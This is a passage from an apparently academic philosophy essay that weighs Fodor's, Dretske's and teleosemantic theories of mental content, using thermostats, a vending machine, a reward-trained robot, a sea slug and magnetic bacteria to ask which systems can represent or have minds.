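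### Does the machinery matter?

Aguilera Dreyse thought Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory might be right about what determines content, but he did not claim that an artefact satisfies it. He complained that the theory leaves out the machinery a system needs to have any content at all. He used an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which sailors knew long before Newton that the tides follow the moon, but could not explain the tides until they knew how the moon produces them. In the same way, he argued, we don't understand representation if we know only which laws connect symbols with things.

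He also imagined a robot that really thinks about horses. Its builders would have to give it sensors and computing mechanisms good enough to keep its symbol "horse" correlated with horses. If the mechanisms fell below a certain level of quality, the symbol would mean something else, or nothing. In a 1998 book, Fodor answered that such mechanisms are a matter of engineering. They explain how a given creature stands in the right relation to horses, but its symbol means horse because of that relation, whatever mechanisms sustain it.

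I think Fodor is right about content. The sailors' correlation was evidence of a hidden cause, whereas Fodor's laws are supposed to constitute meaning. His theory can leave out the mechanism, just as an account of what it is for a clock to be accurate can leave out springs and quartz. The robot example doesn't count against him either. If worse machinery would have changed the symbol's meaning, it would have done so by connecting the symbol with something else, as Fodor's theory implies.

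But the engineering does matter to Aguilera Dreyse's question of which computing systems have minds. He conceded that an angel might stand in the right relation to horses with no machinery at all, but creatures that obey the laws of nature need machinery to do so. If the connections in Fodor's theory require a certain kind of computing system, then describing that kind would help to distinguish systems that could have representations from those that could not. Fodor gave no such description, and neither did Aguilera Dreyse at this point. Saying that the machinery must reach some minimum level of complexity helps little unless the level is specified.

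### Representing without believing

Fodor never meant his theory of content to be a complete account of having a mind. In a note to *Psychosemantics* he wrote that a theory of content could imply that the curved metal strip in a thermostat represents the air temperature, and this would not count against the theory. But a theory that implied that thermostats have beliefs and desires would refute itself. By 1998 he said explicitly that his account allows for "mental representation without thought". That phrase clashes with the usual sense of "mental", so it is clearer to say that on Fodor's view a thermostat may represent the temperature without having a mind.

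Until about 1983, Fodor believed that the content of a representation depends partly on its relations to other representations, so a lone state in a simple device could not have content of the relevant kind. In the paper on paramecia he still denied that thermostats have representational states. His theory allowed a system with no beliefs to have content only once he made content depend entirely on connections with the world.

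This separation weakens the vending machine as a counterexample to the later theory. Fodor could accept that the machine has a state that represents pound coins but deny that it has a mind, since for him a belief is a representation with a particular causal role. It has to combine with other beliefs and with desires to produce what the creature does. The machine's state opens a hatch when the total is high enough, whatever else is in the machine's memory. The separation less clearly protects the 1986 criterion, which was supposed to explain why we should not credit simple devices with mental representations at all. And even if Fodor accepts that the machine has representations without a mind, he still has to say which causal roles turn a representation into a belief, which his theory of content leaves open by design.

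## Dretske: information in digital form

Fodor left open what machinery a system needs before its states can mean anything. Fred Dretske described some of that machinery in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He thought of information as the raw material of minds and argued, in outline, that to have beliefs a system must discard most of the information it receives and let the rest control its behaviour.

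### What a signal carries

A thermometer in one house carries no information about the house next door, even if both are at 22 °C, because its reading would have been the same if the neighbours' heating had failed. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, captured this kind of dependence with his requirement of probability 1, to which he added a term *k* for whatever the receiver already knows. In full, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

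P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

Suppose a chess player gets a message that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she knows that it could have moved to only one other square, the message carries the information that the knight is there. The same message does not carry that information to someone who hasn't seen the board. The second half of the definition requires the signal to add to what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries no information about the tank to a driver who already knows that it is full.

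Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, suppose 0.9 were enough, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that a fruit is ripe and 0.91 probable that it is sweet. The signal would carry both pieces of information, but if the two are independent, it would not carry the information that the fruit is ripe and sweet, because the probability of both is only about 0.83. Second, if two links in a chain of messages were each 0.91 reliable, each link would pass the information on, but the whole chain might not. This would violate what Dretske called the xerox principle, that a copy of a copy should carry the information the original carried. Third, he connected information with knowledge, and if a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from this alone that the next ball drawn will be red.

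An obvious objection is that real signals hardly ever make anything certain, since a voltmeter's spring may weaken and people may hallucinate. Dretske replied that we always hold some conditions fixed when we work out what we can learn from an instrument, and a sound spring is one of them. He called these channel conditions, and compared the practice to calling a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. He admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, thought it a mistake to require a probability of 1, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Dretske's reply saves the requirement, but it makes what a signal carries depend on which possibilities we agree to ignore.

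### The thermostat in bits

One piece of information is nested in another if the second carries the first. The information that Rex is a mammal is nested in the information that he is a dog, and that is nested in the information that he is a poodle.

Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, distinguishes digital from analog by what information a signal carries, rather than by the usual test of whether it has separate states or varies continuously. A signal carries the information that *s* is *F* in digital form if it carries no further information about *s*, apart from what is already nested in *s*'s being *F*. If it carries something more specific about *s*, it carries the information that *s* is *F* in analog form. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much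 coffee there is and what shape the cup is.

A refrigerator thermostat has states of both kinds. Suppose that its column of mercury can stand at any of sixteen whole-degree readings, from −2 to 13 °C, and that all of them are equally likely. Communication theory measures an amount of information by how far a signal narrows down the possibilities, and each halving counts as one bit. A particular reading leaves one possibility out of sixteen, so it carries

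log₂(16/1) = 4 bits

Electrical contacts in the tube close a switch, which starts the cooling, for the eight readings above 5 °C. The closed switch leaves eight possibilities out of sixteen, so it carries

log₂(16/8) = 1 bit

If the column stands at 9 °C, it carries the information that the refrigerator is above 5 °C, but in analog form, because it also carries the more specific information that the temperature is 9 °C. The probability of 9 °C, given only that the switch is closed, is 1/8. The switch therefore carries no information about the temperature more specific than that it is above 5 °C, and it carries this information in digital form.

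Three bits are lost, and Dretske thought this loss made classification possible. The switch gives the same output at 6 °C and 13 °C, which the column cannot do. But the number of bits does not determine the content of the information. A switch that closed for the eight lowest readings would also carry one bit, with the opposite content.

Dretske held that seeing relates to believing as the column relates to the switch. Someone who glances at a playground may see 27 children but come to believe only that there are more than a dozen. A child with keen eyes may take in more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, but she has not learned to extract the information that it is a daffodil. Dretske also cited experiments by Sperling, who showed people an array of nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds. They could identify only three or four, but a marker that appeared 150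 milliseconds after the letters had gone affected which ones they identified. Information about most of the array must still have been available when the marker appeared. These results support a distinction between what people take in and what they can use, but they don't establish that the difference is one of digital coding.

### From digital form to content

The switch classifies temperatures, but Dretske did not think this gave it a meaning, which he thought required complete digitalisation. A state's semantic content, in his sense, is information it carries that is not nested in any other information it carries. Ordinary digital form excludes only more specific information about the same object, whereas complete digitalisation excludes more specific information about anything, including the events that produced the state. If a state carries the information that Rex is a poodle, its content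 cannot be that Rex is a dog. To form a state with the content that Rex is a dog, a system has to filter out his breed. That state will still carry the information that Rex is a mammal, but this is nested in the information that he is a dog.

Dretske used this idea to explain how thoughts can distinguish properties that always occur together. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that a thing is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. Philosophers call this selectivity intentionality, and many have taken it to be the mark of the mental. Dretske thought that even thermometers have first-order intentionality. But by a law of nature all water contains oxygen, so no signal can carry the information that something is water without also carrying the information that it contains oxygen. A person can still believe that something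 is water without believing that it contains oxygen. Beliefs therefore have intentionality of a higher order, which distinguishes even properties that laws or logic tie together. Turner (2014), summarising an essay of Dretske's, counts three orders and puts machines at the lowest. Dretske meant complete digitalisation to provide the higher orders, by making one piece of information the content and leaving the rest nested in it.

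Taken literally, the definition gives no state any content about the outside world, as Chater (1989) showed in *Information and Information Processing*. A closed switch carries the information that it is closed. If its being closed also carries the information that the refrigerator is above 5 °C, then the information about the temperature is nested in the information about the switch and cannot be the content. The same reasoning applies to any brain state.

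Chater repaired the definition by excluding the signal's own state and allowing ties between pieces of information that are nested in each other. He imagined two playing cards that lean on each other, so that neither can stand alone. On the repaired definition, a shout that the left card is up also has the content that the right card is up. So a state can have several contents, although Dretske wanted each state to have just one.

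### Control and error

Dretske thought that some early stages of processing in the brain might have semantic content without being beliefs, because they do not determine what the creature does, whereas beliefs have "a hand on the steering wheel". A signal's effects must also come from the features that carry its information. Suppose your friend always announces himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If this pattern makes you believe that he has arrived, the information it carries has caused your belief. The knocks may also frighten a fly, but the information plays no part in this, because any knocks that loud would have done the same.

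Dretske still had to explain how beliefs can be false, since information, as he defined it, cannot be. He used maps as an analogy. Blue ink on a map means water even where the map-maker has made a mistake, because its function is to carry information about water. No one assigns functions to brain states, but Dretske proposed that these states acquire their functions through learning.

A child learns what birds are by seeing various birds and other animals and having adults correct her answers. When the lessons succeed, some structure in her head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. From then on, every occurrence of that structure means "bird", because it developed to carry that information. If she later points to an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has occurred without that information, and she has a false belief.

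### Why the thermostat fails and the vending machine may not

Aguilera Dreyse explains that, according to Dretske, the thermostat's switch controls the cooling but does not completely digitalise the temperature. The signal that starts the cooling also carries information about the contacts and the current, in which the information about the temperature is nested. The thermostat has only one way of detecting warmth, so it cannot separate the warmth from the way it is detected. A person, by contrast, can recognise a dog by its look, bark or smell, and her state does not indicate which of these prompted it.

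Aguilera Dreyse argued that his vending machine succeeds where the thermostat fails. Its coin acceptor discards a coin's exact measurements and passes on only its kind. The machine also treats pound coins differently from other coins, so it is not merely responding to the fact that something is a coin. Most importantly, thousands of coin combinations put it into the same state, the one that releases a drink. That state carries the information that the customer has paid a pound, but not which coins she used, and one could add a banknote scanner. Aguilera Dreyse concluded that the information is in completely digital form, so Dretske would have to credit the machine with semantic content.

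The argument leaves out learning. Dretske described a device that sounds different tones to tell novice drivers when to change gear, and he denied that it sees or knows the car's speed. Among other limitations, the device cannot change which speeds set off which tone. The vending machine's table of coins is also fixed, and the machine did not learn it. This seems to exclude the machine, whatever information its state carries, but Dretske left room for concepts that creatures are born with. He therefore needs to explain why evolution can supply a ready-made structure but engineers cannot.

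### Where the routes meet

The weakest step in the argument concerns the many combinations of coins. A state that can arise in many ways need not carry information about which one produced it, but it may still carry information about something they all share. In the vending machine, every combination of coins produces the same stored total of 100, as would a banknote. The state that releases the drink carries the information that the total is 100, just as the thermostat's signal carries information about its contacts.

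Whether the state also carries information about money depends on the channel conditions. If forgeries are a real possibility, a total of 100 does not make it certain that the customer has paid a pound, so the state does not carry that information. If we set forgeries aside, the total is 100 exactly when the customer has put in a pound, so each piece of information is nested in the other. On Chater's repaired definition, the state then has both contents. Either way, the payment is not the state's only content, as Aguilera Dreyse's argument requires.

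Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, made a similar point against the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who had hoped that several input channels would tie a state to a distant object. Lloyd imagined a simple creature with two light detectors that moves forward when both of them fire. He took its internal state to represent a light where their fields of view overlap, on the ground that this is the most probable cause. Aizawa replied that light passing from there to the detectors is more probable still. As he worded it, this cannot be right, because light cannot pass from a place unless there was light in that place. But his argument works if the nearer event is the arrival of light at the detectors from any source. If we ignore misfires, the state never occurs without it:

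P(light reaches the detectors | state) = 1 ≥ P(light in the overlap | state)

Aizawa also considered a person who can hear with only one ear. Even if the many nerve fibres from that ear count as separate channels, they all respond to the same eardrum. So by Lloyd's rule, her thought of a trumpet would be a thought about vibrations in her ear.

Dretske's best cases are those in which the routes have no such bottleneck. The sight, bark and smell of a dog reach the brain through different organs, so they share no single event at the senses. But whenever the "dog" state occurs, at least one of the patterns that can trigger it has reached the senses. Dretske would need a reason to exclude this either-or condition as the state's content. Lloyd simply stipulated that only single natural events count. The routes must also meet somewhere in the brain if they all lead to one state, so they may share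 a neural event that comes before that state, like the machine's stored total.

The vending machine therefore doesn't clearly satisfy Dretske's definition, but human beings may fail it for the same reason. If he relaxes it and says that having many routes is enough, both people and the machine satisfy it. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, found that this difficulty is widespread among theories that explain content purely by causes and probabilities. They examined 8 basic theories and 240 hybrids. Some could solve the disjunction problem, and some could explain why a state is about a distant object and not a nearer cause, but none could do both. Their result does not cover theories that add something else, such as the learning that Dretske added. In a 1986 paper, according to Aizawa, Dretske mentioned several input channels as a way of fixing content but went on to include a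 theory of learning.

### When the lessons end

The appeal to learning depends on distinguishing the lessons, which fix what a structure means, from later occasions, when it can be misapplied. Fodor objected that if an aeroplane would have set off the same structure had the child seen one during her lessons, the structure carried at most the information that something was a bird or an aeroplane. In that case, her later remark is not a mistake.

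Dretske could reply that there were no aeroplanes in the lessons, but their absence was an accident, and on his account an accidental correlation carries no information. He could use the same principle to explain why, if all the birds in the lessons had happened to be robins, the child would not have learned to think only of robins.

Dretske's example of water makes the difficulty worse. Every sample of water that a child sees contains oxygen, so he has to explain why she doesn't learn the concept of oxygen instead. He answered that we can test her with rust or air, which contain oxygen, and she will not call them water. The test is sensible, but it uses things that were not in the lessons. If we test the other child with an aeroplane, she says "bird", and by the same reasoning her concept includes aeroplanes.

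Perhaps the structure meant "bird" because an adult would have corrected her and the lessons were training it to respond to birds, even if that training was incomplete. But its meaning would then depend on what the adult means by "bird", so this account can't explain how anyone came to have the first concept. A creature that learns without a teacher would need some other source of correction.

It is also unclear when learning ends. Dretske wrote that the child's concept of water may be refined over time until it is closer to the adult one. If someone corrects a child for calling an aeroplane a bird, the correction is another lesson, and it is hard to say whether she made a mistake about birds or had not finished learning what they are. Slater concluded in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's account does not get from purely natural relations to the kind of intentionality he wanted to explain.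 Buckner (2023) proposed in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that content depends on what a state anticipates, not on informational relations selected from an idealised past. Such a theory need not say when learning stops, but it must explain what makes a state anticipate one thing and not another.

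## Dretske: learning that gives meaning a role in behaviour

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske kept learning at the centre of his theory and also used it to explain how a state's meaning can affect what a creature does. In 1981 he had left room for inborn concepts, but he now held that an animal's reasons cannot explain behaviour that its genes determine.

When Peter reaches for his umbrella, signals from his brain contract the muscles of his arm, and a physiologist could in principle trace every step. If physiology explains why the arm moves, it is unclear what is left for Peter's reasons to explain. Ludwig (1993) raises this problem in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, using the example of reaching to switch on a computer.

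### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske defined behaviour as a process in which an internal state causes a movement. If someone pushes a rat's paw onto a lever, the paw moves, but the rat did not press the lever. The triggering cause of a behaviour explains why the process happened at a certain moment, and the structuring cause explains why that internal state leads to that movement and not to another.

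Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the current starts the door's motor. These events trigger the opening, but they don't explain why the wires run from the thermostat to the garage door and not to the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or wired it that way as a joke.

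The triggering causes of Peter's movement are physiological. His reasons can be among the structuring causes, which explain why a brain state that correlates with rain leads him to reach for an umbrella. The two explanations don't compete because they answer different questions.

### The bird that avoids Monarchs

Dretske's main example in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999) is a bird that vomits after eating a Monarch butterfly that grew up on a toxic kind of milkweed. The next day the bird sees a Viceroy, a harmless butterfly that looks very much like a Monarch, and flies away. It is natural to say that the bird avoids the Viceroy because it thinks the butterfly will taste bad.

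Before the meal, the sight of a Monarch did not make the bird leave. Afterwards the same perceptual state did, and the connection changed because the state goes with butterflies that make the bird ill. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the general conditions exactly. Something that a system does is an action if an internal state causes it by a route that learning established, where:

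1. states of this type correlate with some feature of the environment;
2. the system has learned to produce this type of behaviour when it is in a state of this type;
3. it learned to do so partly because of the correlation.

As in the 1981 theory, learning gives the state its function, so the state now represents the feature and counts as a simple belief. Dretske followed the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong in treating a belief as an internal map by which we steer, and this state now guides the bird's behaviour in that way.

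### Meaning from outside and from within

A thermostat's state also goes with a feature of the world and causes something to happen. Dretske accepted that it has a meaning, but denied that the meaning explains what the thermostat does. As Aguilera Dreyse presents it, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system acts on what its state means only if the meaning helps to explain, through the system's own past, why the state causes what it does.
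2. The thermostat's state turns on the cooling because a designer knew what the state indicates and wired it accordingly.
3. The hypothalamus, a part of the brain, keeps our bodies at about 37 °C because natural selection favoured ancestors in whom it did so.
4. The bird's state makes it fly away because of what happened when this same bird ate a butterfly.
5. So the bird acts on what its state means, and the thermostat and the hypothalamus do not.

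Aguilera Dreyse supports the second premise by pointing out that the thermostat would work as before if we reinterpreted its state as "too hot" or "turn on the cooling". But this changes only our label. A fairer test is to change what the state indicates, for example by moving the sensor from the refrigerator to the kitchen. The switch then indicates that the kitchen is warm, and it still starts the cooling. The trained bird behaves similarly. On an island where every butterfly with Monarch colouring is harmless, the bird's state no longer goes with poison, but the bird still flies away. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, argues that this kind of possibility should not worry us, because a state's meaning can be relevant even if the state could have had the same effects without it.

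The difference must therefore lie in the histories of the two states. The bird's state would not have come to cause flight if it had never correlated with poison, but it is also true that no engineer would have connected the metal strip to the cooling if the strip had never correlated with temperature. In both cases, the connection is explained by what the state indicates, so the argument depends entirely on the claim that the processes by which engineers and evolution make such connections lie outside the system.

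Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that Dretske had not explained why learning should count when evolution and design do not. In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes Dennett's own picture of the mind as a tower of creatures that all generate variations and test them. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection, "Skinnerian" creatures also learn by trial and error, and "Popperian" creatures can test an action internally before performing it. If learning is only one level of this tower, it is hard to see why meaning should begin to play a role in behaviour at that level.

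Butlin mentions the obvious reply that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He rightly calls this unsatisfying, since it gives us a reason to want the requirement but does not explain why it is true. Dretske has a better reply, which is that learning rewires an individual animal because of what that animal has encountered, whereas natural selection affects which individuals are born, each with its wiring already in place. This difference gives a clear sense to the claim that the bird's own past explains its behaviour, but it doesn't show that only such a past can make a state meaningful for the creature that has it.

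Aguilera Dreyse also considers the objection that the account is circular because an animal must already represent butterflies to learn about them. He thinks this is mostly a dispute about words. Before learning, the bird has a state that carries information, and Dretske claims that learning turns this state into something like a belief.

### Which butterflies does the state represent?

Lockery and Stich doubt that learning gives the bird's state any definite content. They imagine a bird that has eaten several poisonous Monarchs, one Monarch that wasn't poisonous, and a Viceroy or two. Its state correlates with Monarchs, with poisonous Monarchs, and with Monarchs or Viceroys. By Dretske's rule, the state represents whichever feature explains why that state came to control the bird's movements. The state therefore seems to represent poisonous Monarchs, because only they harmed the bird.

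They reply with the example of a rat that only sometimes gets food for pressing a lever when a light flashes. By Dretske's rule, the rat's state would represent only the flashes that came with food, and we could not explain why the rat also presses the lever at the other flashes. If a state instead represents everything that sets it off, the bird is never wrong, and the disjunction problem returns.

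Aguilera Dreyse suggests that the state means something like "Monarch-looking bug". On this reading, the bird is right about the Viceroy's appearance but wrong to expect it to taste bad. That describes the bird well, but the expectation then needs its own state, and Dretske's three conditions do not include one. They require only a state that correlates with some feature and a movement that follows.

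### A robot that learns from reward

Dretske said that if a technician adjusts a thermostat, the new behaviour is the technician's achievement, not the thermostat's. But some machines adjust themselves. Aguilera Dreyse's main counterexample is Amelia, a wheeled robot with a gripper and a colour video camera. Its trainers sent it a reward signal whenever it did what they wanted, and it soon learned to sort objects into bins by colour. They concluded that it showed most of the hallmarks of operant conditioning, which is learning from the consequences of one's own behaviour.

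Saksida and Touretzky (1997), in *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, report that they built all of Amelia's tasks in that study as variations of one innate behaviour, the pursuit of objects. Reward changed the strength or direction of behaviour that the robot already had. Touretzky and Saksida (1997), in *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, also tested their model in simulation on a task that psychologists use to study working memory in rats and monkeys. The model learned the task in stages, much as animals do. But Touretzky and Saksida acknowledged that animals learn far more complicated behaviour through conditioning than the robots of the time did through reward.

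Their model has more parts than the standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One of those methods, Q-learning, shows more simply what a machine of this kind changes in itself. For each action *a* that it can take in each state *s*, the robot stores a number Q(*s*, *a*), which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each action, as Butlin explains, it computes an error:

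R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here R is the reward the robot has just received, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the state it has reached. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The robot then adjusts its old estimate to correct part of the error.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the robot corrects half the error each time. It is holding a red object, and its estimate for dropping the object in the left bin is 0.2. It does so, receives a reward of 1, and the trial ends, so there is no later reward to add. The error is

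1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.8

and the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. On the next trial it sees a red object on the floor and picks it up. This earns nothing, and the estimate for doing it was only 0.1, but the robot is now in a state whose best action has an estimate of 0.6. The error is

0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44

and the estimate for picking up the object rises to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.32. Credit for the reward has passed back to the action that made it possible.

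Only stored numbers have changed, but they determine what the robot does when its camera registers red. The change also meets Dretske's third condition. If half the objects were red, each colour had its own correct bin, and the camera's "red" state came on at random, choosing either bin would earn a reward half the time. Both estimates would settle near 0.5, and the robot would form no preference. With a working camera, the robot comes to choose the left bin because the "red" state correlates with red objects.

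Aguilera Dreyse adds SAIL and Dav, two robots with artificial neural networks. The robots learned to find their way around and to recognise speech, though their builders had not programmed them for any particular task. Butlin thinks that even an ordinary image classifier passes the test. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by adjusting its connections whenever its answer differed from the correct label. For example, some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation it came to cause the answer "panda".

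### Conditioning in a sea slug

The sea slug *Aplysia* grows used to repeated touches, but it can also learn to associate one event with another, as in the experiments Lockery and Stich describe. A light touch on the siphon makes the slug withdraw its gill, and a shock to the tail makes it do so much more strongly. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touches on different parts of the siphon. When experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock, the slug's response to activity in that neuron grew stronger, but its response to activity in an unpaired neuron did not. Physiologists traced the change to the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

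This fits Dretske's account closely. A neuron indicates a touch at a certain place, and its influence on the gill increases because a touch there predicted the shock. Dretske might object that he modelled his account on operant conditioning, whereas the slug's withdrawal did not affect whether the shock came. But Lockery and Stich say that *Aplysia* or its close relatives can also learn by operant conditioning, and they argue that in both kinds of learning an internal state gains control of behaviour because of what it indicates.

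Aguilera Dreyse treats the slug as a counterexample because its neurons and the junctions between them already explain its learning. Lockery and Stich would not accept that this explanation is complete. In their view, explaining why one hungry bird avoids Viceroys while another of its species does not requires knowing what each has met before, as well as its circuitry. They are right that the slug's past belongs in the explanation, but we can describe that past as touches and shocks, without mentioning beliefs. This is a serious difficulty for Dretske. He has identified a way that what a state indicates can help explain behaviour, but it occurs in the slug, where attributing thoughts seems to add nothing.

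### Whose purposes does the reward serve?

Dretske did not want to credit machines with thought. In 1993 he argued that intelligence cannot be artificial, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning, while anything artificial comes from a designer. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks.

Amelia's trainers chose what to reward, so one might say that its learning only passes on their purposes. One of Dretske's principles could support this. In an essay that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* reproduces at length, he compared a theory of thought to a recipe. The ingredients cannot include anyone's attitudes, "not even the attitudes and stances of others", just as a recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient.

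The principle rules out explaining the thermostat's purposes by the designer's, but it does not rule out Amelia. The rule that changes the robot's stored numbers uses a signal and some arithmetic, and it would work the same way if the signal came from a charging battery. If a reward fixed by someone else were enough to make learning derived, Dretske would also have to exclude the rat, whose food an experimenter controls, and the child in his own earlier example, whose parents correct her when she misnames a bird. Even the wild bird finds milkweed poison unpleasant because of natural selection, which by Dretske's argument is as much an outside source as an engineer is.

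*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske's 1993 paper, distinguishes two things that he had treated as one. A system may acquire a state that represents something, or a state it already has may come to represent something. Engineers could build in a state that is certain to become a representation once the machine starts interacting with its surroundings. They would have designed the state and even foreseen its meaning, but the state would get that meaning from the machine's own history.

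Dretske could instead accept that learning machines have simple minds. He already credited rats with simple beliefs that differ from human ones chiefly in being accompanied by fewer other beliefs, and on Lockery and Stich's reading the same goes for sea slugs. This position is consistent, and the word "machine" is no reason to reject it. However, we learn little from attributing a belief to the robot Amelia that we can't learn from its stored estimates. Two robots with the same program may sort objects differently because trainers rewarded them differently, and we might say that they have different beliefs about where red objects go. But we can predict the same behaviour in more detail from their stored estimates.

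Dretske could also say that learning was only one condition among several. But he wrote in 1988 that a state acquires "a genuine meaning, at the very moment" when what it indicates begins to explain what it does, and Aguilera Dreyse reads him as making learning itself the dividing line. Amelia and the slug are not counterexamples to the claim that learning is necessary. But if learning is not also sufficient, Dretske needs a further condition to support his statement that "machines don't think", and his account does not provide one.

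### Learning what leads to what

Butlin adds a further condition, though for agency rather than mind. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The system must learn from how its outputs affect what it encounters next, in a way that serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

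AlexNet fails because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Programs that only learn which of several slot machines pays best also fail, since their choices do not change the situation they face. Butlin says that language models trained only to predict the next word fail too. The robot in the worked example passes because it learns to pick up red objects, which brings no reward by itself, because doing so leads to a state in which it can get one. A system still counts as an agent after engineers stop it from learning, as long as its earlier learning explains what it does.

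This is a better account of what separates the bird from an image classifier, but it makes the trouble with robots worse, because the stricter condition excludes AlexNet but admits machines like Amelia. Engineers could also train a second program to copy, state by state, everything a reward-trained agent does. Butlin accepts the odd consequence that the copy would not be an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to the consequences of what it did. If we credit a system with a mind only when this helps to explain its behaviour, as Aguilera Dreyse recommends, it is hard to justify treating the two programs differently, since from now on they will do the same things in the same circumstances.

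An agent in this sense may have no beliefs. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who start from intentional human action struggle to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency, and asks instead what conditions simple behaviour must meet to count as agency. If agency has these simpler forms, a robot that learns from reward can be an agent without being a thinker, and Dretske was wrong to expect one condition to make something both.

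### Perceivers that cannot learn

Burge thinks that Dretske's criterion is both too permissive and too demanding. He notes that snails and flatworms learn by trial and error, and he doubts that anyone looking for a distinctively psychological kind of representation would draw the line just below them. But a creature could also, in principle, be born with working perception and no capacity to learn. It might see how far away its prey is and strike accurately every time, including the first. According to Burge, perceptual psychology would explain its success by what it perceives, whether or not it had ever learned anything.

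Dretske would answer that such a creature has states with meanings, but that its ancestors' history explains why those states guide it as they do. This follows from his argument, but it is implausible. When the creature strikes at a certain distance, its perception of that distance guides the strike, exactly as it would if the creature had practised. Even an animal that learns must have its first perception without the help of experience, and it would be strange if its perception began to count only after it had learned something. To accept that the unlearned perceiver has a mind, Dretske would have to allow that inherited meaning can belong to the animal that inherits it, and he would then need another reason to exclude the hypothalamus.

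## Evolved functions as the source of content

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function of the system that produces or uses it. On most of these theories the function comes from natural selection, so a creature can inherit states with content and perceive well without ever learning anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that a full teleological theory must explain both why a state represents anything at all and why it represents one thing and not another. Most of the debate has been about the second question, but the line between systems with and without minds depends more on the first.

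### How a function makes error possible

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, because earlier hearts helped animals to survive and reproduce by pumping blood, and this is part of why there are hearts now. The noise played no such part. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a rough definition that covers much more than organs. An item has *F* as its "proper function" if, more or less, one of these conditions holds:

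1. The item is a copy of earlier items that did *F*, partly because of the features it copies, and it exists because they did *F*.
2. The item is the product of a device that has the function of bringing about *F*, and that normally does so by producing items of this sort.

An octopus's skin meets the second condition. The mechanism that colours the skin evolved to hide the animal, so when an octopus rests against a rock that no octopus has encountered before, its skin pattern has the derived function of hiding it there.

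Because the definition depends on an item's history, an item can have a function that it cannot perform. A diseased heart, for example, still has the function of pumping. Even typical members of a kind may fail to perform their function, as when most mating displays attract no mate. Millikan argued that theories that define function by what a thing can do now cannot explain such failures well.

Teleosemantics treats misrepresentation as a failure of this kind. A state that has the function of corresponding to some condition can still occur when the condition is absent, and then it is false. Dretske's strict notion of information did not allow for misrepresentation. The state is false even if nobody judges it to be, just as a heart can be diseased without a doctor diagnosing it.

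### The bacterium and the bar magnet

In 1986, Dretske looked for a natural example of error and thought he might have found one in certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. Oxygen is poisonous to them, and following the field takes them down to sediment that has almost none. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die.

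Whether the bacterium has made a mistake depends on what its internal state represents. If the state represents the direction of oxygen-free water, the bar magnet has caused an error. If it represents the direction of the local magnetic field, the state is accurate, even though the bacterium died by following it. The history of selection does not obviously settle which it represents, since the internal magnets of earlier bacteria led them to the sediment by lining them up with the field. Dretske's solution at the time was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant condition, which the bacterium cannot do.

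Millikan looked instead to the system that uses the state. In her theory, every representation stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. In the bacterium, the magnets are the producer and whatever drives it along their line is the consumer. The state's content is what it had to correspond to in the past to explain why the consumer's behaviour helped bacteria of this kind survive. Swimming along the line helped because there was less oxygen in that direction, and the magnetic field itself did the bacteria no good. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* therefore give the state's meaning as something like "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen".

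This makes the content depend on biological detail. Many real magnetic bacteria need a little oxygen and gather at the boundary where the oxygen runs out. By Millikan's method, the bacteria's state would mean that the boundary is in this direction, even if their magnets were exactly like those in Dretske's example.

The method also applies to signals between animals. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau uses it to interpret monkeys' alarm calls, whose meaning depends on when the hearers' response would help them survive. A honeybee's dance is more complex, because the length and direction of one part vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. One rule pairs every possible dance with a place, and the other bees find food in the usual way only when the rule holds.

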